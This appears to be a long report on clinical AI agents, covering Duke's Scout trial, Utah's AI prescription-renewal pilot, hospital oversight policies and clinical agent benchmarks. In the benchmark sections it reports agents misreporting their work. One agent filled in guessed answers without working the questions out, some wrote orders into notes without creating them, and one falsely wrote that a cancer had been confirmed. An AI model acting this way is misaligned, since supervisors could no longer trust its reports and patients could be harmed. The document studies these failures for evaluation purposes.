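Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 clinical staff in seven specialties (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). A senior physician in each specialty designed a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for a specialist meeting, and chose ten patient charts for it. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the EHR alone, and the researchers randomized which came first. They asked participants to verify their work when using Scout. The senior physicians then scored the results without knowing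 who had produced them or whether that person had used Scout.

With Scout, average completion time fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, and perceived workload fell by almost 9 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy, completeness and relevance, each scored from 0 to 10, were no worse with Scout, within a half-point margin that the researchers had set in advance. Completeness was 0.84 points higher. Participants still rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because people feel surer of facts they have found themselves.

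A language model acting as a judge checked Scout's output claim by claim and found 51 errors in 70 outputs. People then reviewed all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients. The judge had marked 17 of these claims as unsupported, but 11 of them had support in the chart. Two more were true but lacked a proper citation, which left four faulty claims, or about 2% of the 187. Scout had not invented any of the four, and some relied on outdated information that later notes contradicted.

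A sample of five patients is small, and checking claims one at a time cannot reveal what Scout left out. The physicians' completeness scores partly address that, but each specialty had only one evaluator, who had also written its task. Unlike the hour counts from Epic's customers, though, this is a randomised comparison against ordinary practice.

Duke also gave Scout to 213 pilot users, who submitted 6,641 queries between September 22 and December 31, 2025. More than half asked for summaries or broad chart review. By the end, about 70 people were using it each week. Users rated only 4.2% of the answers and gave 62.5% of those a 4 or 5 out of 5.

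### Agents that talk to patients

UC San Diego Health uses an agent to phone patients preparing for a colonoscopy. Healthmonix (2026), a healthcare analytics company, reports that the agent started in December 2025 and had completed more than 4,000 calls by May. The share of patients who missed their appointments fell from 10–15% to about 6%. Healthmonix describes no comparison group, so other changes at the clinic may explain part of the fall. The patients' net promoter score, which measures how willing people are to recommend a service, was 84.

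Before launch, UC San Diego made more than 500 test calls, analysed how the system could fail and had nurses try to provoke errors. When nobody approves each sentence an agent says, much of the supervision has to consist of such testing. A nurse who later finds that the agent gave the wrong fasting instructions can correct the script, but the patient may already have lost the appointment.

Duke Cancer Institute is expanding a voice agent on its nurse triage line, which patients call about symptoms and other concerns. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on December 3 that the agent would go to all eight locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. Whether this is safe depends mainly on how many of the diverted calls needed a nurse quickly. A fever can be an emergency for a patient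 on chemotherapy, even if the caller mentions it while asking about an appointment.

Some agents also decide whom to contact. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Ochsner continuously review primary care providers' patients and reach out about screenings, laboratory tests and care after a hospital stay. The paper cites the newsletter Hospitalogy for this and gives no results. It also mentions a planned cardiology scheduling agent at Duke and an Oxford pilot in which agents draft treatment plans for cancer meetings.

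### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent may only renew a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, changes to treatment plans, and controlled or addictive substances.

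To renew a prescription, a patient starts on a webpage that checks whether they are in Utah. The system then retrieves their prescription history and lists the medicines that qualify for renewal, according to IT Brief UK. A chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects, missed doses, changes in health and other medicines, and the software checks for drug interactions and other reasons not to renew. If the software finds something unusual or is uncertain, it leaves the decision to a clinician, Medical Economics (2026) reports. Otherwise it recommends renewal, usually for 30, 60 or 90 days.

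Physician review is due to shrink in stages. The pharmacy benefit company Healthesystems sets out a 12-month plan in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and Doctronic reports monthly on the agent's decisions and the physician's.
- For the next 1,000 patients, licensed clinicians review every decision afterwards.
- Once the oversight period ends, according to IT Brief UK, no clinician reviews the renewals that the system clears.

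Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the agent, and may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

Sources disagree about what the figure of 250 refers to. Medical Economics reports 250 decisions in each class of drug, while Healthesystems and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* report 250 patients in total. If the total is 250 patients, the 192 drugs would average little more than one patient each, and some could leave the first phase without any reviewed renewals.

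In May, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Healthmonix gives 97% for an early Doctronic pilot but names no source, so the state's figure is the better one to use.

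At these rates, the agent would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. A physician can stop those renewals during the first phase, but in the second, the patient may already have the medicine when the reviewer objects. Some disagreements may reflect a physician's caution rather than real danger, and the published percentages don't separate the two. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

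The first phase is too small to establish that the renewals are safe. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 patients. This is the usual 95% upper limit, which is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

Members of Utah's medical licensing board objected both to how the state set up its AI prescription-renewal pilot and to the pilot's risks. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, said its members learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of them asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and that none is a doctor. Utah's AI office answered that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly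 agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. That reply was fair for the first phase, but the board's concern about automatic renewals applies mainly to the period after it.

The agent also might not see the patient's full record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the record from a patient's in-person provider. Without that record, the agent relies on the prescription history and the patient's answers. Someone taking a blood pressure drug might not know that last month's test showed worse kidney function, and the prescription history wouldn't show it.

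Utah waived the state rules that prevented Doctronic from piloting AI prescription renewals, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in August the pilot was still in its first phase, more than halfway through its planned 12 months. Utah's programme allows such pilots to last one to three years, so the later phases could run beyond January 2027.

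### How many health systems use agents

In a survey of health-system leaders, 3% were actively deploying agents, and about 75% were focused on pilots or exploration. Consultants often repeat the 3% figure, and *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) traces it to a Microsoft study published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025.

The 3% figure is a year old, and Epic has since given Agent Factory to early adopters, so the share is probably higher now. It is still a better guide to agent use than Epic's statement that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, which counts any of Epic's roughly 120 AI features. A hospital that uses only chart summaries would be in the 85% but might not count itself in the 3%.

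McHugh and Higley warn that executives may think they have automated a task when they have only turned it into coordination, exception handling and oversight. Calculating net savings would require subtracting the time spent on that work from Ochsner's 1,000 hours and ECU's 20 hours a week.

### Who has to click "accept"

At UCHealth in Colorado, AI may recommend treatment and prepare orders, but "a clinician must click 'accept,'" says Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, in *Kill switches, guardrails* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital). UCHealth's agents work on documentation, billing, scheduling and patient flow. They have no access to ordering, and staff can shut them off at once. Zane attributes the limit to regulation, liability and culture, and thinks the models could already do more. An agent could start by running in the background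 and be given autonomy once it has proved accurate.

Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag Health System in California would set the same limit for a different reason. Once software influences a care decision, she told Becker's, "the physician owns that outcome." Hoag had deployed no agents by April, and Azeez-Narain doubted that the audit trails and legal frameworks needed for full deployment broadly existed. Better models would weaken Zane's argument for the click but do little to address her concern about physician responsibility.

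At Yale New Haven Health, whether an agent may act alone depends on the type of work. Lee Schwamm, the system's chief digital health officer, requires a person in the loop for all clinical decision and diagnostic tools. In operations and administration, an agent may act alone, with periodic audits, once it has passed extensive human checks and exceeded preset benchmarks.

Healthmonix reports that Karandeep Singh, UC San Diego's chief health AI officer, distinguishes three kinds of system in describing where clinical AI is heading. In the first, a clinician verifies each suggestion. In the second, the system acts within limits and a clinician reviews afterwards. The third consists of agents that people govern as a whole. Yale's division can be hard to apply to the colonoscopy calls. A reminder of the appointment time is administrative, but the same call may also cover whether the patient should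 stop taking a blood thinner.

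## How often do agents complete clinical tasks correctly, and where do they fail?

In 2026 tests run outside live hospital systems, the best agents fully completed about 28% to 57% of long clinical and administrative tasks. They often got most of a task right but missed something, such as an order, a dose or a follow-up test. No clinician corrected the agents during these tests, so the figures indicate how much faulty work would reach a supervisor, not how much would reach a patient.

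### A hundred cases from real consultations

Of these tests, *PhysicianBench* (May 2026) comes closest to the cholesterol case. Its 100 tasks cover 21 specialties. Liu and colleagues adapted them from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question. The specialist reads the patient's record and recommends tests, treatment or a referral, so each case came with a real specialist's answer. Eleven clinicians reviewed the instructions, the medical reasoning and the grading criteria, and the average task needed at least two rounds of review. The records come from real patients, but the researchers changed names, dates and some values to protect privacy.

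The benchmark has 670 checkpoints, or grading criteria, with between five and nine for each task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every one. For the adrenal case, Liu and colleagues list six things the agent has to do:

1. Retrieve the cause of the condition, the current doses and the recent test results.
2. Judge whether the current dose is adequate.
3. Propose a specific new dose.
4. Create a cardiology referral in the record.
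5. Plan what to do if the symptoms don't improve.
6. Write a complete note with no unsafe recommendations.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model in that run, passed two of the six.

Code grades the agent's orders by searching the record for the right drug at the right dose, for example. For a calculated figure such as a stroke-risk score, software works out the correct value, a language model finds the agent's value in its note, and code compares the two. A language model also grades the agent's reasoning and notes against a detailed rubric.

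Each of 12 models attempted every task three times. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on average, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. Liu and colleagues report no score for physicians, so we can't use these results to compare agents with people. A busy specialist might also miss one of six or seven hidden criteria. Supervisors can still use the scores to estimate how often a run needs correction, which is more than half the time even with GPT-5.5.

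### One success and three in a row

GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1) and 28.0% on all three attempts (pass^3). Liu and colleagues also estimate a 57.4% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3).

If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the other two figures could be calculated from pass@1. An agent would succeed on all three attempts about 10% of the time (0.463³) and on at least one about 85% of the time (1 − 0.537³).

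| GPT-5.5 on *PhysicianBench* | If all tasks were equally hard | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt (pass@1) | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Success in all three attempts (pass^3) | 9.9% | 28.0% |
| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 84.5% | 57.4% |

The reported figures differ from the calculated ones because successes are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 139 of its 300 runs, and 84 of those successes came from the 28 tasks it always completed. On the other 72 tasks, it succeeded in about a quarter of its runs.

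An agent that has repeatedly handled one kind of case well is more likely to do so again, which helps a supervisor only if they can tell which kind of case the agent is handling. GPT-5.5 completed 59.0% of endocrinology attempts but only 29.2% in nephrology and urology, a group with just eight tasks. By type of work, its scores ranged from 40.7% for treatment planning to 54.9% for working up a problem and assessing risk. These differences are far too small to separate the tasks it always completes from the ones it never does. A hospital would do better to run its own common tasks several times each, since one success doesn't show that the agent can complete a task reliably.

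On roughly three tasks in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A physician could make the same request twice about the same record and get a complete plan only once. Running the agent again and comparing the results would catch some of these failures. It would help less with the roughly four tasks in ten that the agent failed on every attempt, especially if it made the same mistake each time.

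### Missing orders, missing doses and wrong facts

Liu and colleagues grouped the failed checkpoints by the kind of work each one tested. The typical problems in the last column come from their closer look at the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Kind of work | Average share of failures, 12 models | GPT-5.5 | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% | A dose, monitoring plan or safety warning is missing |
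| Action execution | 18.8% | 19.4% | The order is in the note but not in the record |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% | The note repeats an earlier mistake |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% | The agent never retrieved the information |

These percentages are shares of all failures, not failure rates. Agents may have failed fewer retrieval checkpoints partly because there were fewer of them. A missed search can also cause a reasoning failure later, so the 12.4% probably understates how much poor searching contributes to failures.

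In most reasoning failures, the agent reached the right general plan but left out a specific element that the graders required. In the cholesterol case, for example, it might choose a suitable statin but omit the repeat test. Outright wrong conclusions were rare for both models. A physician who checks only whether the treatment is right could therefore approve many plans that the graders would fail.

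The most common action failure was an order that the agent wrote down but never created, like the adrenal patient's cardiology referral. Action failures make up a similar share of all failures for strong and weak models, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that turning decisions into orders is a problem largely independent of a model's capability. Their other results suggest that better models do make fewer of these errors. GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every subtype they counted, including orders never created. Its share of action failures was similar only because it also had fewer failures of other kinds.

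In some failures, the agent contradicted the chart. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that one patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed the proton pump inhibitor pantoprazole. A reader who didn't reopen the medication list would see nothing wrong with the sentence.

The agent made a more dangerous mistake in the adrenal run. It mistook the patient's secondary adrenal insufficiency for the primary form because of a high renin result. It then recommended starting fludrocortisone, which it described as "essential" in its summary. Fludrocortisone replaces a hormone that patients with the secondary form still make. It can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and cause fluid overload, and the patient already had high blood pressure.

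Other tests also find a gap between reaching the right answer and doing the necessary work. In *KlinikeBench* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks but met every criterion in only 29.4%, so a clinician who judged it by its diagnoses would greatly overestimate how often it completes tasks correctly. It scored 89.9% for asking the required questions but only 44.1% for completing the required tool actions.

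Scale Labs reports that the best of 16 systems on *CliniCARE-Bench* (August 2026) gave the correct verdict 76.1% of the time. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when a verdict counted only if the investigation behind it was also sound. Every system also withheld verdicts too rarely, which matters for escalation because an agent has to recognise that the record doesn't settle a question before it can hand the decision to a clinician.

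### Small errors over many steps

The tasks in *PhysicianBench* took 27 tool calls on average. If every call had the same, independent chance of being right and a single mistake made the run fail, an agent that got 99% of calls right would complete about 76% of 27-call runs (0.99²⁷). An agent that got 95% of calls right would complete about 25%. To complete 95% of runs, an agent would have to get about 99.8% of calls right.

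Agents have scored higher on shorter tasks. MedAgentBench, a Stanford test from 2025, has 300 tasks, most of which need only one operation, such as retrieving a laboratory value or placing an order. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports a top score of 69.67%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. That is 23 percentage points above GPT-5.5's score on *PhysicianBench*, although GPT-5.5 is a much newer model.

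Agents' actual completion rates don't follow the formula closely, because errors aren't independent. The clearest evidence comes from *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, April 2026), a test of administrative work that divides 135 tasks into 1,698 subtasks, or about 12.6 per task. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own computer-use software, passed 82.8% of the subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 9% of whole tasks (0.828 to the power of 12.6), but it completed 26.7%.

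The likely explanation is that errors cluster in some runs, leaving fewer in the others. In the adrenal case, one wrong diagnosis led to both a wrong drug recommendation and a faulty note, so several checkpoints failed for the same reason. A physician who corrects the diagnosis before the agent writes its plan could prevent the errors that follow from it.

Agents can also recover from errors, as the adrenal agent did when it widened its incomplete search of the problem list. Extra steps can therefore make a run more reliable, but they don't guarantee success. On *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 made about 16 and completed only 29.3% of tasks. Kimi-K2.6 also made about 42 calls per task but completed 17.0%.

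The formula is most useful for showing why a small error rate becomes serious over a run with many steps. It can't predict a particular agent's success, and it leaves out runs in which every step is acceptable but the patient is still harmed.

### Forms, portals and the effect of the harness

Bedi and colleagues built a simulated EHR, two insurer websites and a fax system, based on more than 100 hours of watching staff at work. The tasks include requesting prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment), appealing refused claims and ordering medical equipment. Companies already sell agents to do this work. The main example in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) is an agent that moves information from a patient's record into an insurer's website to request an MRI.

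The best agent in the April test, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tools, completed 36.3% of tasks. It passed 96.5% of the subtasks for retrieving information and 70.7% of those for final actions such as submitting a form, but only 61.3% of those that needed clinical reasoning.

When Bedi and colleagues read through the runs of Claude Opus 4.6, they found three recurring problems:

- The agent reached an insurer's form and needed a detail that it hadn't collected from the record. People go back for such details, but the agents rarely did.
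- The agent avoided downloading and uploading files, even when the insurer needed a document.
- The agent forgot information from earlier steps because it hadn't saved it in the notes that the harness provided.

A better harness could reduce all three. In the researchers' standard harness, which provided only screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks. The same model completed 51.9% when it received a structured list of the buttons and fields on each page, according to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), an independent leaderboard. With step-by-step instructions for each task, agents in the standard harness exceeded 90%. A hospital with a stable, well-documented process might therefore get much better results than the main score, but someone would have to write those instructions and update them whenever an insurer changed its website.

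The highest score on the leaderboard in June was also 51.9%, shared by Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran those tests itself with a different harness and says the results are not directly comparable with the published ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 36.3% came from better models.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) tested models in different harnesses to separate their effects. The model explained the largest share of the differences in scores, while the harness and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter. No harness was best for every model and task. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) added healthcare-specific support, such as checks that an action had taken effect, to agents running tasks from three medical benchmarks. The share of tasks completed at least once in three attempts rose in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and test setting. A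 score therefore describes a particular combination of model and harness, and a hospital that replaces either one should test the agent again.

Strict grading also magnifies any mistakes by the grader. Bedi and colleagues used a language model to judge 521 of their subtasks, or about four per task. They checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with 93.3% of them. If the disagreements were spread evenly, nearly a quarter of tasks would contain at least one disputed grade, although many of those would have failed anyway.

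Tasks that depend on insurers' rules are harder still. *CHI-Bench* (May 2026) tested agents on prior authorisation, insurers' reviews of care, and care management, and gave them a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 28.0% of tasks in one attempt, and no agent completed more than 20% in all three attempts. Errors in clinical reasoning accounted for 35.4% of failures, unfinished workflows for 23.3% and breaches of policy for 13.2%.

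### Vague requests and anxious patients

Physicians' requests are often less complete than the instructions in *PhysicianBench*. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such requests in June, using 324 sessions based on real hospital records. Each session has four requests that build on one another. A physician might first ask for a potassium result, then ask "And the kidney function?" and later ask what to do "given all this". The agent has to work out what the physician means and decide whether to search the record or question a simulated patient.

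Du and colleagues conclude that leading models are not yet reliable in this role. They grade more leniently than *PhysicianBench*, because an agent can pass a turn by meeting a threshold of 60% or 75% of the criteria, though it must pass all four turns to pass the session. They also cite an earlier study in which performance fell by 39% on average when researchers spread incomplete requests over several turns instead of making one complete request.

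When grading, Du and colleagues infer correct tool use from the agent's reply, reasoning that it couldn't report the right values without retrieving them. This works for a potassium result but is less reliable for write actions such as orders, because an agent can say it has placed an order without doing so.

Agents that talk directly to patients can fail at triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. *PatientAgentBench* (July 2026) covers 1,200 scenarios and ten models. Almost every model completed the tasks that patients asked for, but pass rates for triage ranged from 32% to 88%, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. An agent that fails triage could book the appointment a patient asked for when the patient needed an emergency department. A service like Duke's nurse triage line would learn very little about that risk by counting completed calls.

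### The newest scores

In June, the newest model on the *PhysicianBench* leaderboard was still GPT-5.5. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research test first published in June and updated in October, reports more recent results. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 of its 75 tasks (57.3%), compared with 24 (32%) for the older Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 38 (50.7%). Each model attempted each task once, and the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 46% to 68%, so its lead over the next two models could be due to chance.

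The overall figure of 57.3% combines very different kinds of work. Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks that required answering questions from patient records, nine of ten that required finding tumour areas on pathology slides, and two of ten on MRI scans. It passed four of the eight tasks that required finding every error in a large set of records. None of the nine task categories involves prescribing or referring a patient, so the overall figure is not evidence that agents have become better at placing orders since May.

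In this test, the researchers gave the agents 51 questions in a single task. Claude Opus 5 never worked out 24 of them and instead filled in the most common answers from its training examples. A supervisor could miss this failure because the finished file still had 51 answers. Opus 5.5 gave parts of the work to subagents and answered all 51 correctly.

| Test | Date of score | Work tested | Best score |
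|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 2025 | Mostly single operations in a record | 69.67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |
| *HealthAdminBench* | April 2026 | Insurance and equipment paperwork | 36.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| *PhysicianBench* | May 2026 | Specialist consultations with orders and notes | 46.3%, GPT-5.5 |
| *CHI-Bench* | May 2026 | Insurance and care management under written policies | 28.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
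| *KlinikeBench* | September 2026 | Diagnosis with required questions and actions | 29.4%, Claude Opus 5 |
| *HealthAgentBench* | October 2026 | Images, record searches and data analysis | 57.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The tasks and pass rules differ too much for the table to show a trend. For example, Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5 on the Microsoft tasks, but it scored 28.8% on *KlinikeBench*, slightly below Opus 5, when it had to complete every part of a diagnostic visit.

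Agents still fail some tasks that they complete on other attempts. *ShellBench* (November 2026) tested models on everyday computer tasks outside medicine. With each model in its best harness, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 65.3% of tasks in one attempt and 53.0% in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 65.3% and 52.7%. Both models repeated their successes more reliably than GPT-5.5 did on *PhysicianBench*, although the tasks were different.

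### What the tests leave out

In most of these tests, the patient is a fixed record. Du and colleagues include a simulated patient, but they prepared its answers in advance from hospital data. Such a patient can't refuse a statin, misunderstand a message or remember a side effect after the agent has finished. The tests also leave out other staff, such as a nurse who calls to question a dose.

The test software is also simpler than a hospital's. HealthRex's *SimEHR*, from the Stanford group behind *PhysicianBench*, points out that agents in many tests receive data that is already organised. They don't have to find the right tab, read a scanned report, notice an abnormal result that nobody flagged, or sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft. The group has released a realistic simulated EHR and plans a version of *PhysicianBench* that runs in it. Scores could well be lower there because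 agents would have more ways to fail.

Pass rates also don't distinguish between minor and serious failures. A run fails *PhysicianBench* whether it omits a follow-up date or recommends a harmful drug. A supervisor would want those counted separately, since an agent that fails less often could still be more dangerous. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that tests should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output.

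The most important omission for supervision is whether clinicians catch and correct the agent's errors. Liu and colleagues list work with simulated physicians as a future step. A physician who notices a missing referral can order it in less than a minute, and the patient may never be affected. If the physician doesn't notice, the clinic fails to make the referral. A hospital needs to know how often the agent and the clinician together get the case right, and how long the checking takes. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) finds that most evidence still comes from technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, and that few studies follow agents in routine care. Duke's trial of Scout did measure clinicians and software together, but Scout only reads the record.

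## How can a series of acceptable steps end in harm?

A step is often acceptable only under certain conditions, and a later step can remove one of them. Postponing a blood test by two weeks is reasonable if someone will make sure the test happens. If the agent then closes the task that held the reminder, the delay is no longer safe, but nobody has a reason to revisit it. A clinician could approve both steps and read an accurate final summary without noticing the problem.

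### The warfarin patient

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who takes warfarin after a blood clot in a vein. Warfarin prevents clots, but too much causes bleeding. Clinicians adjust the dose using the INR (international normalised ratio), a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots. The usual target is 2.0 to 3.0.

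The patient's INR has been stable, but the next test is due while the patient is travelling. The agent works under bounded delegation, meaning it acts without approval for each case, within limits that clinicians have set in advance. It takes the four steps below, shown with illustrative dates.

| Step | Why it looks acceptable | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the test from June 1 to June 15 | The protocol allows a short delay | Someone now has to make sure the new test happens |
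| Continues the current dose | No result calls for a change | The dose depends on an ageing result |
| Tells the patient that the last INR was in range | The statement is true | The patient may feel less need to arrange a test |
| Closes the outreach task | The agent has contacted the patient | The only reminder disappears |

June 15 passes without a test. If the patient started an antibiotic on June 8 that strengthens warfarin's effect, the first sign of trouble could be a bleed. Asking the patient whether anything has changed would not reliably replace the test, because clinicians can find no reason for nearly half of out-of-range INR results (Witt, Clark and colleagues, 2016, *Guidance for the practical management of warfarin therapy*).

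A clinician who approved each step separately would see four sensible requests, perhaps on different days. To object to the fourth, the clinician would have to know that the reminder belonged to the outreach task, that no other reminder existed and that nobody was responsible for the June 15 test. The final summary, "Patient contacted, test moved to June 15, dose unchanged, last INR in range," would also pass review because it contains no false statement.

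*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives the common advice to place human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions. That would not help much here, because all four steps look minor and staff could reverse any of the three administrative ones in a minute.

### Do agents make this kind of mistake?

Liu and Liu do not report a real case, but tests have found agents making similar mistakes. In *PatientAgentBench*, agents often completed a patient's immediate request without checking it against the patient's medicines, other conditions or care history. This was most pronounced in administrative tasks, where the clinical context seemed irrelevant, and moving an INR test is a task of this kind.

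*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARD, a test built from real hospital records. In one part, four models managed ten patients' care, one tool call at a time. Of their actions, 11.5% moved a patient to the next stage of the reference course of care. Another 53% were valid exploration that did not advance it, and 28% ran into an unmet prerequisite, such as a missing result. Of the runs that never reached the end, 56% finished with a prerequisite still unmet.

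In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra went ahead with simulated cancer surgery before retrieving the biopsy report. It then wrote incorrectly that cancer had been confirmed before the surgery. In another part of the test, the much smaller Qwen3-14B classified a patient as ready for discharge or follow-up and listed nothing outstanding, even though a biopsy result was pending.

These models are no longer the newest, and the 11.5% figure understates their useful work because it excludes reasonable checks. Still, physicians did better on the part of the test that asked for a separate judgment at each decision point. Three physicians answered 50 of these questions and scored on average 19 percentage points higher than the models at choosing the next actions.

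Most tests cannot detect the warfarin failure. *PhysicianBench*, for example, starts each task with a fresh copy of the record, so a reminder that an agent deletes in one task is restored before the next.

### How an early error spreads through the record

All the agent's statements in the warfarin case were true. But when an agent saves a false or incomplete statement in the record, that statement can affect later decisions, because the next clinician or agent reads it as part of the patient's history.

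In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) describe how this could happen with AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations. A wrong dose in a signed note may reappear in the next medication list. If the note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. Review before signing is a weak defence against the omission because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

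Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested two commercial scribes on five acted visits in Spanish and English, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. In one visit, the patient reported not hearing well and the interpreter left this out. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". A later reader would have less reason to ask about hearing than if the note had not mentioned it. The test was small and used the scribes' August 2025 versions, so its rates may not apply to current products.

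In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how a diagnosis added to a record by one model affects another model's summary. Using records from 300 hospital admissions, they had the first model rewrite a passage and add a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, that was not in the record. The second model then summarised the hospital stay. To isolate the effect of the added diagnosis, they compared each summary with one based on the same rewritten passage without it.

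The added diagnosis carried over into 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and into 16.1% when it was unrelated. The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The researchers planted these errors, so the results show how readily an error spreads once it is in the record, but not how often agents introduce one.

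Even AI summaries with no planted errors made later summaries slightly worse. When AI summaries filled half the record, a model judge rated the accuracy of later summaries 0.47 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than when copied snippets of human notes filled the same space. The difference was only about half the normal variation between runs. Rewording the copied notes had no measurable effect, so Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci attribute the decline to the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

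Summaries can also drop details that qualify a statement. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* lists timing and uncertainty among the details that AI documentation can lose. For the warfarin patient, "INR 2.4 on May 4" might become "INR in range". An agent that reads the shorter version in July could treat it as a current result and postpone the test again.

### Action depth, causal coupling and recovery margin

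Liu and Liu use three measures to describe how exposed a patient is to this kind of failure. Temporal extension is how long an action's consequences remain unresolved. Action depth is the number of consequential actions the agent has taken since a clinician last reassessed the case or renewed the agent's authority. Causal coupling is how much earlier actions change the information, workflows, patient's condition or options that later decisions depend on.

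The warfarin case has an action depth of at most four, but its causal coupling is strong because closing the task removed the means of noticing a missed test. A mandatory review after every 20 actions would therefore not catch this case. A single summary saved in the record can also have strong causal coupling if many people and agents rely on it.

Recovery margin is the remaining opportunity to correct the patient's care. It has at least three parts, which Liu and Liu call reserves. They suggest the indicators in the table for a patient on warfarin.

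| Part | What it depends on | Indicators for the warfarin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Biological reserve | Whether the patient's condition still allows effective correction | Latest INR and its trend, symptoms of bleeding or clotting, changes in health |
| Operational reserve | Whether staff can test, review, contact and treat the patient in time | Days until the test deadline, time needed for a result and its review, whether the patient and a reviewer are available |
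| Epistemic (informational) reserve | Whether there is enough reliable information to recognise a problem and choose a response | Age of the last INR, completeness of the medicine list, source of the dose instructions |

Liu and Liu advise against combining the three parts into one score, because strength in one cannot make up for a critical gap in another. A patient who answers every call and lives beside a laboratory still has an unknown INR until someone tests it. Liu and Liu treat a missing result as uncertainty, never as a sign that the patient is well.

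The same two-week delay can also be riskier for some patients than for others. Someone who lives hours from a laboratory or an emergency department has less time to get a problem corrected. A health system could respond by giving agents less authority over these patients' care, but that restriction could itself cause harm if no clinician is available to do the work.

### Undoing an action and redirecting care

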